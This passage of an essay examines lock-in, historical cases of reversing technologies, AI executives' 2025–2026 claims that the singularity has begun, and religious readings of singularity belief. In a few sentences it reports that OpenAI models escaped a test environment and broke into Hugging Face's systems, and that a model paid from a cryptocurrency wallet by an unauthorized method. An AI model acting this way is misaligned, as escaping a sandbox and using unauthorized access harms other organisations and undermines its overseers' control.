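Writers disagree about whether a definition of lock-in should mention an actor. Ord's definition refers to features of civilization that are "almost impossible to change". *What is lock-in?* reports a narrower definition from Riedel in 2021, which required a single AGI decision-maker with unchanging values at the top of the world order. *AGI and Lock-in* instead defines a feature as locked in once far fewer long-term outcomes remain likely than before.

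This definition avoids the problem with the soft point, because a system counts as locked in if its guardians would never want to change it, even if they could. The report concedes that the definition treats a society trapped by one ruler's hasty decision the same as a society that has considered its values for centuries and is unlikely to change its mind. Some lock-in, such as a permanent guarantee of basic rights, might even be welcome.

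### Investment, skills and knowledge

Most things that people call irreversible are only expensive to reverse. By the 1980s, refrigerators, air conditioners and factories worldwide depended on chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. After a 1987 treaty, governments cut production in stages, owners kept their machines until they wore out, and rich countries helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Rich countries had ended nearly all production of the main chemicals by 1996, and the rest of the world followed by 2010. The investment in existing equipment was a real obstacle, but companies have to replace worn-out equipment anyway.

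Phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals took less time than the ozone layer will need to recover. The chemicals stay in the air for decades, and scientists don't expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about 2066. If governments had waited for the worst effects before acting, those effects would have continued for several more decades.

An early choice can also persist because everyone has adapted to everyone else, which economists call *path dependence*. Sweden drove on the left, and no driver could sensibly change sides alone. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters wanted to keep it that way, but the government switched the whole country to the right at 5 a.m. on a Sunday in September 1967. The state could make the change, with difficulty, even though individual drivers could not, so whether the choice could be undone again depended on the actor.

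Lost skills are harder to replace than equipment because nobody may know exactly what was lost. In the 1980s, American factories made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for nuclear warheads. When the government needed more of it around 2000, the old plant had closed, few records remained and nearly all the experts had left. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that modern purification removed an impurity the original had depended on, which its makers had not known about.

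They recovered the skill, but it took years. In the worked example, a lost skill lengthens the delay d. A country that had forgotten how to run its electricity grid without AI could presumably relearn this in a decade, but that would be too slow to help in a week-long emergency.

Once knowledge has spread, there is no way to make everyone forget it, but people can stop using it. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and had dismantled them all by 1991, although its scientists still knew how to make them.

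### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Japan's abandonment of firearms, the most famous example of a society turning back from a technology, is largely a myth. Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, argued in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun* that Japan adopted firearms in the 16th century and then abandoned them for more than two hundred years. He took this as proof that people can control technology. *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, accepted that the episode had happened but doubted that an example from a long peace in a closed, feudal country proved so much.

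Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s because the archives contradict it. A 1588 decree ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials mainly enforced it against the carrying of swords, which marked the warrior class. Villagers in the main parts of one domain, Kumamoto, had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In 1687, the villagers of Matsumoto had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and the number of guns had grown to 586 by 1836.

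Both supporters and opponents of gun control have nevertheless repeated the story in English-language writing. *AGI and Lock-in* also cites it as an example of a stable policy that ended when an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, found that for much of the period villagers treated guns as farm tools, using them to frighten or kill animals that damaged crops but not in their conflicts with one another. Japanese society had kept the technology and the knowledge but given up one use of them. That restraint depended on the government facing no foreign war and few serious rebellions. From the 1840s, as people grew afraid of masterless samurai and other armed strangers, villagers again treated their guns as weapons.

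## Claims that the point has already been passed

Since early 2025, several people who build AI or profit from it have said that the singularity has begun or that we have already passed its event horizon. People who think they have passed a point of no return have little reason to look for a way back.

### What each speaker meant

On 23 February 2025, Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote on his social network X, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity." According to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk's big warning on the AI 'singularity'*, Musk means the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence. Two days later, D'Monte (2025) explained the metaphor to newspaper readers in *Is AI on the cusp of a singularity?*. In his one-sentence post, Musk combined a claim about intelligence with an image of irreversibility without explaining how they are connected.

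In January 2025, Sam Altman published a six-word story that read "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that it might be about the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment happens. His June essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kahn (2025) explains in *Past the event horizon?* that, in AI circles, a takeoff starts when AI begins to improve itself. Altman added that he meant an early stage of this, in which researchers use AI to build better AI. He called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement".

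A year later, Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" on the podcast Relentless, in the episode *Sam Altman – How to Start a Startup*, released on 25 July 2026 (Morse, 2026). He called it the moment that he and his colleagues used to talk about at lunch "in a very not-serious way". Reporters supplied their own definitions. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself and may be hard to control, while *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) took him to mean AI that surpasses humans.

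Musk said in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity". In February he called a new social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). In late July he wrote, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity" (quoted in Axios, *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*). Being superhuman at many things is a much lower standard than surpassing human intelligence, since pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic in the 1970s.

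Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying that humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity". The phrase means that the singularity is near, without specifying how near. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential".

The brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, gave the most exact date. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes their August letter to investors as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity" on 1 January. The wording in the letter (Stripe, 2026) is more modest: "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". In a further passage, quoted by ftav in *The silicon god delusion*, the brothers explain that they "simply saw a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start companies. ftav mocks the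 letter for stating vague notions with total certainty. But without the word "singularity", the claim is fairly plain and is only about fast growth.

Jack Clark of Anthropic made the most detailed case, in a lecture to the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. "The singularity is here," he said. In the published text (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*), he uses the word to mean a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He cited AI's results in mathematics, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. This is also a claim about fast growth, but in science rather than business.

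Clark quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but he evidently does not believe the future has become unforeseeable, because in the same lecture he gave a forecast from one of Anthropic's own models. If AI keeps improving, American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from a little over $30 trillion now, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news report.

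### From "in" to "on the eve of"

In an interview released on 6 December 2026, Altman said that the "SF crowd is right that we are on the eve of the singularity" (quoted in Stanciuc 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Taken literally, Altman's three statements go backwards, from past the event horizon in June 2025, to inside the singularity in July 2026, to the eve of it in December.

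Altman may have been using "singularity" to mean different things. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December he was talking about prediction, and wanted a limit on how far AI may exceed people so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". If the singularity is the point where prediction fails, it is still ahead as long as people can predict. Altman admitted that he could make no confident prediction even about 2029, and had no strong intuition about how quickly models much smarter than people could achieve things. He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because people would get smarter too. Hans Moravec described the same moving horizon to Vinge in 1982.

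In July he seems to have meant that AI had become as powerful as he and his colleagues once imagined. Both statements could be true under those definitions. He may also simply use the word loosely, which a listener who heard only one of the interviews could not have known.

### An event horizon on a smooth curve

Altman wrote in 2025 that progress looks "vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", but is "one smooth curve". In the July interview he again described progress as a single exponential with no decisive tipping point. This seems to conflict with the image of an event horizon, which is a definite boundary.

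Smooth change is compatible with a point of no return. In physics, a traveller may cross a black hole's horizon without noticing. Similarly, AI could improve smoothly while people lost the ability to turn back at some moment.

It is hard to see how Altman could know that this moment has passed. The position of a black hole's event horizon depends partly on what will fall in later, so no measurement at one place and time can find it. A claim to be past the horizon is therefore a claim about the future, and to support it Altman would have to show that nobody will be able to reverse the development of AI.

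The smooth curve can't show that the point has already been passed, because an exponential looks the same from everywhere along it. If something doubles every year, its growth over the next five years will be 32 times its growth over the last five. That was as true thirty years ago as it is now, so the curve would have looked just as steep before the "takeoff" as after it.

A smooth curve also doesn't have to be gentle. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the essay's reassuring tone, writing that "the default is for everything to be not fine".

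Altman is probably right on a weaker reading of his claim. An aircraft past its point of no return can't go back to where it took off, but the crew can still steer it and choose among the airports ahead. Similarly, people are unlikely to return to a world without AI, but they can still decide how fast to develop it and what to use it for. Altman assumes that they can in both his essay and his call for limits.

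### Experts who disagreed in July

Altman's July interview came out days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Musk's post was a response to news that included this incident. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove a singularity, in which he thought people would lose control of an AI and the AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

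Jackson is right about the incident, but his definition is stricter than the ones used by the people he was answering. An AI could start an intelligence explosion by doing nearly all AI research, even if it worked only on goals that people had set.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI has advanced much further on some than on others. He doubted that future generations would ever look back on "a single magic moment", and was sure no such moment would come this decade. He thought Hassabis's term "foothills" was safer.

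Marcus and Altman agree that there is no single moment. Altman concludes that the singularity is a gradual process already under way, while Marcus concludes that the word "singularity" doesn't describe anything that has happened. That part of their dispute is about language, but they also disagree about the forecast for this decade, which time will settle. The mathematical proofs that AI produced in the following months are weaker evidence against Marcus than they might seem, because he had already acknowledged a lot of progress on some dimensions.

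### What would settle the matter

| Version | Sense | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Collisons: business trends have broken upwards | Fast growth | Official figures show many more new firms for several years, and the firms last. | The rise fades, or most of the new firms earn almost nothing. |
| Clark: science is speeding up | Fast growth | By 2030, useful drugs, materials and machines arrive several times as fast as in the 2010s. | They arrive at about the old pace, whatever happens in mathematics. |
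| Altman in 2025: the takeoff has started | Self-improving AI | AI progress keeps accelerating after people hand most of the research to AI. | AI does the research, and progress holds its pace or slows. |
| Musk: AI surpasses human intelligence | Superhuman AI, which the other senses often assume | AI outperforms the best specialists at nearly all intellectual work. | People remain clearly better at important kinds of it. |
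| Altman in December 2026: prediction is about to fail | Unpredictability | Specific forecasts about AI's inventions keep failing, even a year or two ahead. | Such forecasts keep proving right after AI has far surpassed people. |
| Musk and Altman in 2025: the event horizon | Irreversibility | Governments or all the leading companies together try to halt development, and fail. | They halt it, and the halt lasts. |

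Stripe has some evidence for the Collisons' version. The company told Kahn that incorporations through its service for new firms more than doubled in 2026 and that new sign-ups rose by 50 percent. The median new business also earned 50 percent more than the previous year's had at the same stage. Some of that growth may come from customers who would otherwise have used a competitor. In Census Bureau data, the number of new one-person firms nationwide has risen by 20 percent since 2025, while the number of new larger firms has stayed roughly flat. That is a big change in a short time, though a wave of layoffs could explain part of it, because people who lose their jobs sometimes start working for themselves.

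Clark's version will take longer to test outside mathematics and software. In September, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a lung drug that it had created with generative AI. The trial, which Sanders says will involve 320 patients over 52 weeks, will take just as long however well the drug was designed.

Economic statistics may not settle the argument either, because Clark and Altman disagree about what the statistics will show. Clark's forecast requires the American economy to grow by about 10 percent a year until 2030, which is about three times its long-run average if the 10 percent is adjusted for inflation. Altman said in December that GDP might fall even as people's lives got much better, because AI makes things so cheap. Weak growth would count against Clark's forecast but not Altman's.

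Altman's gentle version is the hardest to refute. As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, if the singularity can begin while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new AI ability as another sign of it. Altman did make some dated forecasts, though. He expected systems capable of "novel insights" in 2026, and that year's results in mathematics proved him right. He also said that robots able to do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. But both forecasts are about what AI can do, so fulfilling them would not show that nobody can turn back.

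### From "it has begun" to "it cannot be stopped"

Many people who hear that the singularity has begun will conclude that it is too late to stop it. Written out, the argument needs more than that:

1. AI has begun to improve AI.
2. The process will keep going if nobody interferes.
3. Nobody who could interfere will do so successfully.
4. So the process can't be stopped.

The announcements establish at most step 1. Step 2 depends on how much each improvement helps produce the next. Step 3 is about people and institutions, and no measurement of AI's abilities can establish it.

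Even a process that feeds itself may be easy to stop. When operators raise the power of a nuclear reactor, each splitting atom causes slightly more than one other to split. If all the neutrons came out at once, an excess of one part in a thousand could multiply the power thousands of times within a second. Fewer than one in a hundred neutrons come out late, some by many seconds, but they slow the rise enough for operators to stop it by lowering control rods. Whether people can stop a self-feeding process depends on how much time they have and whether they have working controls.

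People still have ways to control AI. According to Axios, they choose the research goals, check the results and run the huge computing centres that train the models. No single company can stop the whole process, because its competitors would continue, but all of them together might be able to, or governments might be able to make them. Two of the people who announced the singularity seem to agree that people still have control. Clark told the IMF that AI was still under human control, although the time left to build safeguards had shrunk to a few years. Altman said in December that he was not very confident nothing would go wrong if "we push the button on full RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, which suggests that people can still decide not to start it.

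Experts have been wrong before about technologies that seemed inevitable. In his essay, Altman promises "intelligence too cheap to meter", echoing Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who said in 1954 that electricity would one day be too cheap to meter. In the early 1970s the commission expected about a thousand American reactors by the year 2000. About a hundred were running by then, because costs had risen, demand had grown more slowly than expected, and many people had opposed new plants. Utilities cancelled more than a hundred orders. The precedent is imperfect, since reactors can't design better reactors, as AI is claimed to do with its own successors, but it shows that an industry can be well under way, with government support and large investments, and still stop expanding.

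### Who benefits from inevitability

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025) that technology companies manufacture the appearance of inevitability. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". He says a prediction can help to fulfil itself, because investors fund advanced AI when they hear that it is near, researchers follow the money, and governments hesitate to regulate companies that might win a race for their country. Other kinds of AI research then run short of money and people.

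He noticed that forecasters have long placed human-level AI five to twenty years away, close enough to attract investment but far enough away to postpone accountability. The announcements of 2026 placed it in the present instead. People are easier to hold accountable for claims about the present, but such claims may also make the public feel that there is nothing left to decide.

The people making these claims have a stake in AI. Most of the leading AI start-ups build on Stripe's platform. On the day of its letter, Stripe also confirmed that it was buying OpenRouter, an AI company. Primack and Lawler (2026) put the price at more than $8 billion in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Clark spoke in Bangkok. Clark admits to both narrating what is happening in AI and helping to cause it.

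A speaker's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, however. A roofer who profits from repairing leaks may still be right that a roof leaks. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the singularity has begun, and that an executive would be 90 percent likely to announce it whether or not it had. The announcement should then leave the listener's estimate at 30 percent. If the executive would be only 60 percent likely to announce it when it was false, the estimate should rise to 39 percent. The speaker's interest makes the announcement weaker evidence, but it gives no reason to go below 30 percent. It also matters less when outsiders can check the evidence, as they can with a mathematical proof but not with Stripe's sign-up figures.

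O'Sullivan's account also has a weakness, because it can explain almost anything an executive says. On this account, Altman is attracting investors when he promises abundance and presenting himself as humanity's guardian when he calls for limits on AI. Evidence against it would have to come from what companies do, such as accepting a limit that made them lose their lead.

O'Sullivan doesn't claim to show that superintelligence won't arrive. He writes that his proposals, which include public ownership of computing power and proof of safety before release, don't depend on whether it does. He sees the distribution of power over technology as a political choice in either case. He and Clark could therefore both be right. Clark himself asked the finance officials in Bangkok for unusually strict international rules.

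## Whether the singularity is a religious idea in secular form

Some critics trace talk of an inevitable singularity to money, others to religion. The second group argues that people who expect a superintelligence to save or end the world are retelling the Christian story of the last days, with a machine in God's place. They call the singularity a secular *eschatology*, the theological term for teaching about the end of history.

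The charge also exists as a joke. Many American evangelicals expect a Rapture, in which Christ lifts the faithful to heaven. According to the SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity*, a character in Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division* calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used a variant of the phrase, *The Rapture of the Nerds*, as the title of their 2012 novel.

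### Noble, Geraci and Gray

The historian David Noble gave the thesis its longest history in his 1997 book *The Religion of Technology*. His account starts in the ninth century, when, according to his publisher Penguin Random House, the useful arts became connected to the idea of redemption. The Kirkus Reviews review of the book highlights two early impulses behind technical ambition, the conviction that the world would soon end and the hope of recovering knowledge lost in Eden.

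Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, applied the idea to computing under the name "Apocalyptic AI", which is also the title of his 2010 book. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) found three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies in which to live there. He found the same elements in popular books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. In these books, the body limits what people can learn and eventually dies, and people escape it by "uploading", or copying their minds into machines. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect future minds to bring back the dead as simulations. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, considers such promises important "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and funding.

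The British philosopher John Gray calls the singularity a recycled apocalypse and uploading "a high-tech Rapture". In *Are Sergey Brin And Mark Zuckerberg God-Builders?*, he finds a precedent in a group of Bolshevik intellectuals who believed that science would give people godlike powers, including immortality. They drew on Nikolai Fedorov, an Orthodox mystic who wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. One of them, the trade minister Leonid Krasin, tried to freeze Lenin's corpse in 1924 with a refrigerator imported from Germany, hoping that someone could later revive it.

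### Where the parallels fail

| Parallel | In the religious story | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A coming break in history | God ends the present age, as he has revealed. | Nobody claims a revelation. The argument names causes, such as AI that improves AI, which outsiders can measure and people might stop. |
| An all-powerful being | God made the world and has no limits. | People would make a superintelligence, and it would need chips and electricity. There might be several. |
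| Escape from death | The dead rise, and the saved live forever. | Uploading requires a technique that may not work. Many people who expect superintelligence fear that it will kill everyone. |
| A chosen few | The faithful see the end coming and survive it. | Some insiders do claim special foresight, but most versions have everyone share the same fate. |

Religious prophets have also set dates, so having a date does not distinguish the singularity from prophecy. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return in about 1843, and his followers eventually settled on 22 October 1844. When nothing visible happened, some of them concluded that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven. Von Foerster's date for an infinite population also proved wrong, but demographers could identify which premise had failed and roughly when.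 Anyone who announces that the singularity has begun, and counts every new product as a sign of it, is reasoning more like Miller's followers than like von Foerster.

Kevin Kelly, who had criticized Kurzweil's charts in 2006, raised a different parallel in a conversation with the historian Nils Gilman in September 2026. In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, Gilman (2026) quotes him as saying that people who talk this way expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with "nothing in between". Kelly is religious himself but doesn't believe in any earthly utopia, and expects things to improve slowly and unevenly, with new problems at each step. His complaint is fair to much popular writing, but less fair to the research on gradual disempowerment, in which people might grow richer while losing their influence.

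Kelly also thinks people can recognize a singularity only in retrospect, just as nobody noticed at the time that language was about to reorganize human life. But language probably developed over many generations. In August 1945, people knew within days that the atomic bomb had changed war.

### A movement that tried to keep religion out

The singularity has had its own movement, which makes it easier to compare with religion. Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept. Eliezer Yudkowsky then redefined it as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined the singularity as a "natural, non-mystical" event, or "something really cool that happens when we press a button". He allowed members to have religious motives but asked them to mention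 these at most once and keep them out of the engineering.

The principles also rule out the idea of a chosen few. Someone who wanted to be the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind would not count as a singularitarian. Singularitarians could hope for godhood only if they believed it was open to everybody.

But another of the principles is titled "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god, and holds out the possibility of "life without bound, without end". This gives critics strong evidence that the hope resembled a religious one. Yudkowsky now calls everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete", and he became one of the best-known people warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* still uses the word "Singularitarian", and its writer has it on a business card and hopes that more people will adopt it.

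### Whether religion influenced the idea

People who compare the singularity to religion may be claiming that religion influenced the idea, that religion explains why people believe in it, or that the resemblance shows the belief is false. Each claim needs its own evidence.

A resemblance between religious and technological ideas does not show that one influenced the other. Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, makes this point in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*. The horse collar, better glass-making and the spread of windmills came before the medieval prophecies that Noble treats as his first major case. Barnes suspects that people wanted the technology anyway and then justified it in the Christian language of their time. He also complains that Noble quotes religious-sounding engineers on modern projects without showing what proportion of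 engineers they were.

There is better evidence of religious influence on the idea of immortality through technology. Fedorov acknowledged that he drew on Christianity, and some of the God-builders used his work. The Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin later influenced some people who hoped to transcend human limits. The idea of an intelligence explosion has different origins. Butler started from Darwin, while Turing and Good started from the machines they knew. Good's five steps mention neither immortality nor a new world.

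Human extinction fits the religious model worst. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, point out that many religious apocalypses are catastrophic but temporary, whereas thinkers began to consider the permanent end of the species only in the Enlightenment. In their surveys, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction this century was 5 percent among American participants and 15 percent among Chinese participants. The difference was not statistically significant, the samples were small, and the question covered every cause of extinction. Still, the result does not support the idea that people need a Christian culture to expect the end of humanity.

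Culture may matter more for what people hope machines will do. Geraci contrasts American books about uploading with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories introduced their first robots. In Shinto, manufactured objects can have spiritual power, as trees and rivers can, so a robot could have a place in the sacred order without ending the present world.

### Why people believe it

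Fear of death is the most obvious psychological explanation. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, the year he predicts for the singularity. Kelly noticed that hopeful predictions about technology often fall just within the predictor's lifetime. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012 on 95 predictions of human-level AI and found no sign of the pattern. Individual forecasters may still be deceiving themselves, but their ages don't explain the predicted dates in general.

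A wish for comfort also explains hopeful beliefs better than frightening ones. Good wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Gray (2023) recounts in *The human era is ending* that by 1998 Good thought "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", because international competition would stop people from preventing a takeover by machines. Good and Yudkowsky both gave up a comforting conclusion for a frightening one while keeping the idea of an intelligence explosion. But frightening beliefs can also be attractive. Gilman thinks that company heads enjoy seeing themselves as prophets. Matthew Billet, a psychologist, told the German broadcaster DW that people can tolerate distressing threats more easily if they expect to play a part in the apocalypse and believe that a utopia will follow.

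Billet and his colleagues surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada. Their paper, *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026), reports that about a third of Americans expected the world to end in their lifetime. Particle.news' *Study Finds Apocalyptic Beliefs Widespread in North America* reports that Americans who expected a near, human-caused end saw greater risks, including technological ones, and were readier to support sweeping action. This is a correlation, and either belief could cause the other. Someone who reads about AI and concludes that it is dangerous will then expect a near, human-caused end. Many people also hold beliefs about the end of the world without being religious, so the finding doesn't show that religious people are more likely to expect an AI catastrophe.

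AI experts' views on risk seem to vary with their knowledge of the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked experts whether they agreed that people could always just turn off AI systems that behaved badly. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is hard for people to check), 15 percent agreed, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Learning about the problem may have made the first group more worried, or worried people may have been more likely to study it.

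None of this shows whether the experts are right. But a psychological explanation for a belief does give the people who hold it a reason to check their arguments, much as doctors should have a colleague examine their own relatives. Someone who longs for the singularity could ask whether equally good evidence would convince them of something unwelcome.

### Whether the resemblance makes it false

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle rejected the theory and thought its supporters were influenced by Genesis. The theory won acceptance because of evidence, above all the faint radiation from the early universe that astronomers detected in 1964. Krasin's experiment on Lenin's body also owed much to religion,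 and it failed because condensation made the corpse decay faster.

Barnes notes that Noble could show little more about the atomic bomb than that J. Robert Oppenheimer used religious imagery, but the bomb still worked. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* (2026) reports that scholars have also described climate change as a secular eschatology, but thermometers show that the world is warming. Since both true and false predictions can resemble prophecies of an apocalypse, critics also have to show that the evidence for the singularity is weak.

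The science journalist John Horgan at least tries to argue from evidence. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls telling an audience of believers in 2008 that science had made little or no headway against cancer and schizophrenia. Others can check that claim in a way they cannot check the word "cult". The claim is too pessimistic about cancer, since the American death rate from the disease has fallen by about a third since 1991.

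A more careful version uses the poor record of prophecy as evidence. A contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, had a success rate of zero, and that the singularity belonged with them. This avoids the genetic fallacy, because a long run of failures is a reason for doubt. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for such cases puts the chance of success on the next try at

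(s + 1)/(n + 2)

after s successes in n tries. After 98 failures and no success, the chance is 1 percent. But that is only a starting point. If someone then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely to exist if the prediction is true as if it is false, the odds rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a chance of about 17 percent.

The record also depends on which predictions are included. Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called arguments over which past cases to use "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one it claims is better. He thought past cases were a good guide when they closely resembled one another and the new case, as when students predict how early they will finish their homework. He denied that self-improving AI had any such set of past cases, adding "I am not the prophet Daniel." The record of extinction predictions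 can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a success.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI as a threat to human existence for weak evidence. In some, they found an "almost messianic confidence" that machines would match or surpass people and become conscious. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money and politics that AI depends on. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil also argue that speculative takeover scenarios already influence policy and divert attention from present harms. Their examples include a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction.

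They also found that in stories of a sudden takeover, people have only a "kairos window" in which to act. *Kairos* is Greek for the decisive moment, and in the New Testament it often means the time God has appointed. The word suits the style of many warnings, but the time to act can also be limited for ordinary reasons, as with rabies, which has to be treated before symptoms appear.

The gaps that Bareis and colleagues found are a good reason to distrust those papers, but a weaker reason to doubt the intelligence explosion itself, because Good's argument doesn't require machines to be conscious. The review also covered only papers listed in two academic databases by September 2024, so it left out the later measurements by Epoch AI and METR, which do address bottlenecks.

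Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, compared the Rapture and the singularity in a recent British debate. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports that she used the comparison to ask why people keep describing AI's future as either salvation or annihilation, not to deny that AI is dangerous. She suggested that prophecies of doom have always served partly to criticize how people live now. Steven Croft, a former Anglican bishop of Oxford, replied that the risks need attention whatever language people use for them.

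### The sceptic's own roots

Gray (2026), in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, applies the comparison to the sceptics, arguing that resistance to the idea of conscious machines comes from the belief that God gave souls only to humans. This may describe some sceptics, such as Klainerman, whose doubts about machine creativity owe something to his belief in a reality beyond the physical world. It doesn't describe Thorstad, whose objections concern diminishing returns and would apply equally to research by people. If Gray meant his history to refute the sceptics, he would be committing the genetic fallacy himself.

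Confidence that the world will carry on can have an explicitly religious source. In Genesis, God promises after the flood that seedtime and harvest will not cease while the earth remains. John Shimkus, an American congressman, read that promise aloud at a 2009 hearing on climate change and said the earth would end only when God declared it was time.

Ordinary experience produces a similar confidence without any religion, because nobody alive has seen a change as large as the one believers in the singularity predict. But experience covers a short period. By Robin Hanson's estimates, the number of farmers doubled about every 860 years, while the industrial economy has lately doubled about every 15 years. Someone in 1700 who expected growth to continue as before would have been badly wrong, although most people who expected the Last Judgement would have been wrong too.

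Yudkowsky predicted in 2010 that people would find a suitable precedent whatever happened. If one AI suddenly improved itself far beyond everything else, they would compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would compare that to the invention of farming. If nothing happened, they would compare the singularity to the apocalypse of Daniel.

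## How religious writers have answered

Scholars who call the singularity a disguised religion have mostly studied engineers and inventors. Religious writers have given their own answers, and they disagree with one another about as much as secular writers do. Few doubt that AI is becoming very powerful. They differ over whether people still choose how it develops, and whether anything people build could end history.

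### Catholic teaching on power and choice

The Catholic discussion started from the environment. In the encyclical *Laudato Si* (a letter of formal papal teaching), Francis (2015) wrote that people stand "naked and exposed" before their growing power, "lacking the wherewithal to control it". He thought they had some superficial controls, but no ethics, culture or spirituality strong enough to teach self-restraint. He blamed a "technocratic paradigm", the habit of treating everything as raw material to master and use up.

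Pope Francis rejected the premise of endless growth because it assumes the earth's goods are infinite. Roodman's model of world output also no longer reached infinity once it included exhaustible resources.

The encyclical seems to contradict itself on control. Drawing on the theologian Romano Guardini, Francis described technology as absorbing everything into its "ironclad logic", and called it "inconceivable" nowadays to use technology as a mere instrument. This is close to Ellul's view. Four paragraphs later, he wrote that "we have the freedom needed to limit and direct technology". His examples suggest that both could be true, because the logic is a strong pressure that people can resist. Some cooperatives of small producers, for instance, choose cleaner methods and a less consumerist life. But a cooperative that slows down does not slow its competitors, and the examples don't show that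 a whole economy could resist in the same way.

Ten years later, two Vatican departments applied this teaching to AI in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note that Francis approved. It treats superintelligence as a hypothetical prospect that some researchers welcome and others fear. Much of the note is about the word "intelligence". It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, relationships, conscience and the desire for truth, while AI performs tasks. The note therefore calls AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

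This distinction does not affect Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which requires a machine that can design better machines. Design is a task in the Vatican's sense, so a machine might do it very well without a conscience. But the distinction does block the inference that machines matter more than people if they outperform them. If human worth comes from being made in God's image, it does not depend on how well people perform.

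The Vatican is less certain about control. The note states that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", but adds that control over them may diminish as they learn more independently. The incidents of 2026 fit both statements. For example, the OpenAI model that paid from a cryptocurrency wallet was working on a test that people had set, but nobody had authorized its method. The note says that the danger to human survival "demands serious attention", but ranks misuse by malicious people as more pressing.

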